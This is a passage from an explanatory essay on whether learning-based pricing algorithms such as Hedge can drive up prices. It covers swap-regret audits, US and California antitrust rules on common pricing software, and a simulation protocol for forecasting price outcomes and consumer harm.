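Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the seller with the fixed distribution, since its swap regret does not vanish. They also show that a test of external regret would be too lenient. In a market they construct, one seller manipulates a mean-based learner such as Hedge into charging high prices in a constant share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet their external regret vanishes.

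The reply is convincing if every seller has to pass the test, because two sellers with vanishing swap regret cannot keep prices high when their costs are equal. When costs are unequal, Maiti and colleagues found that the typical price still depended on the step sizes. The rule would also penalise incompetence. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Aaron Roth, who worked on the fixed-distribution result, says, "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb". Roth adds that this has not historically been illegal. In the same article, Jason Hartline argues that collusion takes two, so a seller must always have some way not to collude. Hartline would allow only algorithms with no swap regret, but accepts that this would not prevent every bad outcome when algorithms compete with people.

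### What American law looks for

American antitrust law focuses mainly on agreements between firms. As Hartline and colleagues explain, recent court decisions require evidence of an agreement, and the Supreme Court described tacit collusion in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". Courts may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but only with further evidence that the firms did not act independently. In its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, the Justice Department alleges that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents.

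California's *AB 325* makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. According to the Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763*, the term covers software that two or more people use to process a competitor's data in order to recommend, align, stabilise or set prices. A separate provision bars anyone from coercing another firm to adopt the software's recommendation. The law's starting date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

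The act also makes it easier to bring a case. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint need only make an agreement plausible, without alleging facts that tend to exclude independent action. But Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* says firms using their own proprietary tools remain unaffected. Two Hedge sellers who each wrote their own program would therefore fall outside these provisions, whether they settled on a high price or cycled around one.

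Some local rules apply even without an agreement. Hartline and colleagues describe San Francisco's ban on algorithmic rent-setting as an outright prohibition, which applies regardless of what happens to rents.

None of these rules depends on whether prices settle. "Stabilise" is only one of the uses listed in California's definition, so cycling prices alone would not exempt sellers who agreed to use shared software. Price movements could still matter as evidence. For example, several sellers resetting their prices at the same moment might help make an agreement plausible, although a shared default setting could also cause simultaneous resets.

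### A protocol for forecasting

To predict what a pricing program will do, a forecaster should simulate it from many starting points, including some where the sellers start with different probabilities, because some of the cycles in the road games exist only if both drivers start with identical probabilities. The forecaster should also vary the step size widely, for example from 0.01 to 50 on payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and give different sellers different step sizes. The simulation should store the logarithms of the probabilities, since rounding small probabilities to zero can make Hedge appear to settle.

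Next, the forecaster should run pairs of simulations with the same random numbers but starting probabilities that differ by one part in a billion. If the two paths separate, forecasts of individual prices will soon be useless, and the forecaster should predict frequencies and averages instead.

Researchers should report results as distributions, because an average over runs can describe an outcome that never occurs. For example, Maiti and colleagues ran 100 simulations and reported how often each transaction price occurred. The standard error of an outcome's estimated probability is at most five percentage points with 100 runs and 1.6 with 1,000.

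The forecaster can choose the length of the simulation by comparing averages over successive windows, each twice as long as the last. The averages converge if prices follow a regular cycle. If the averages keep swinging, as they do in the market with loyal customers, the forecast should give their range. It should also give first-year results, since a firm may replace its software long before prices reach their long-run pattern.

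Finally, the forecaster should report the average harm to consumers alongside the final price, by calculating the loss of consumer surplus in each round from the prices customers paid and then averaging the losses. In the linear duopoly, sellers who alternate together between 0.40 and 0.80 cost consumers an average of 0.120 per round compared with the Nash price. A forecaster who stopped the simulation in a low-price round would measure no loss, and one who stopped it in a high-price round would measure a loss of 0.240.
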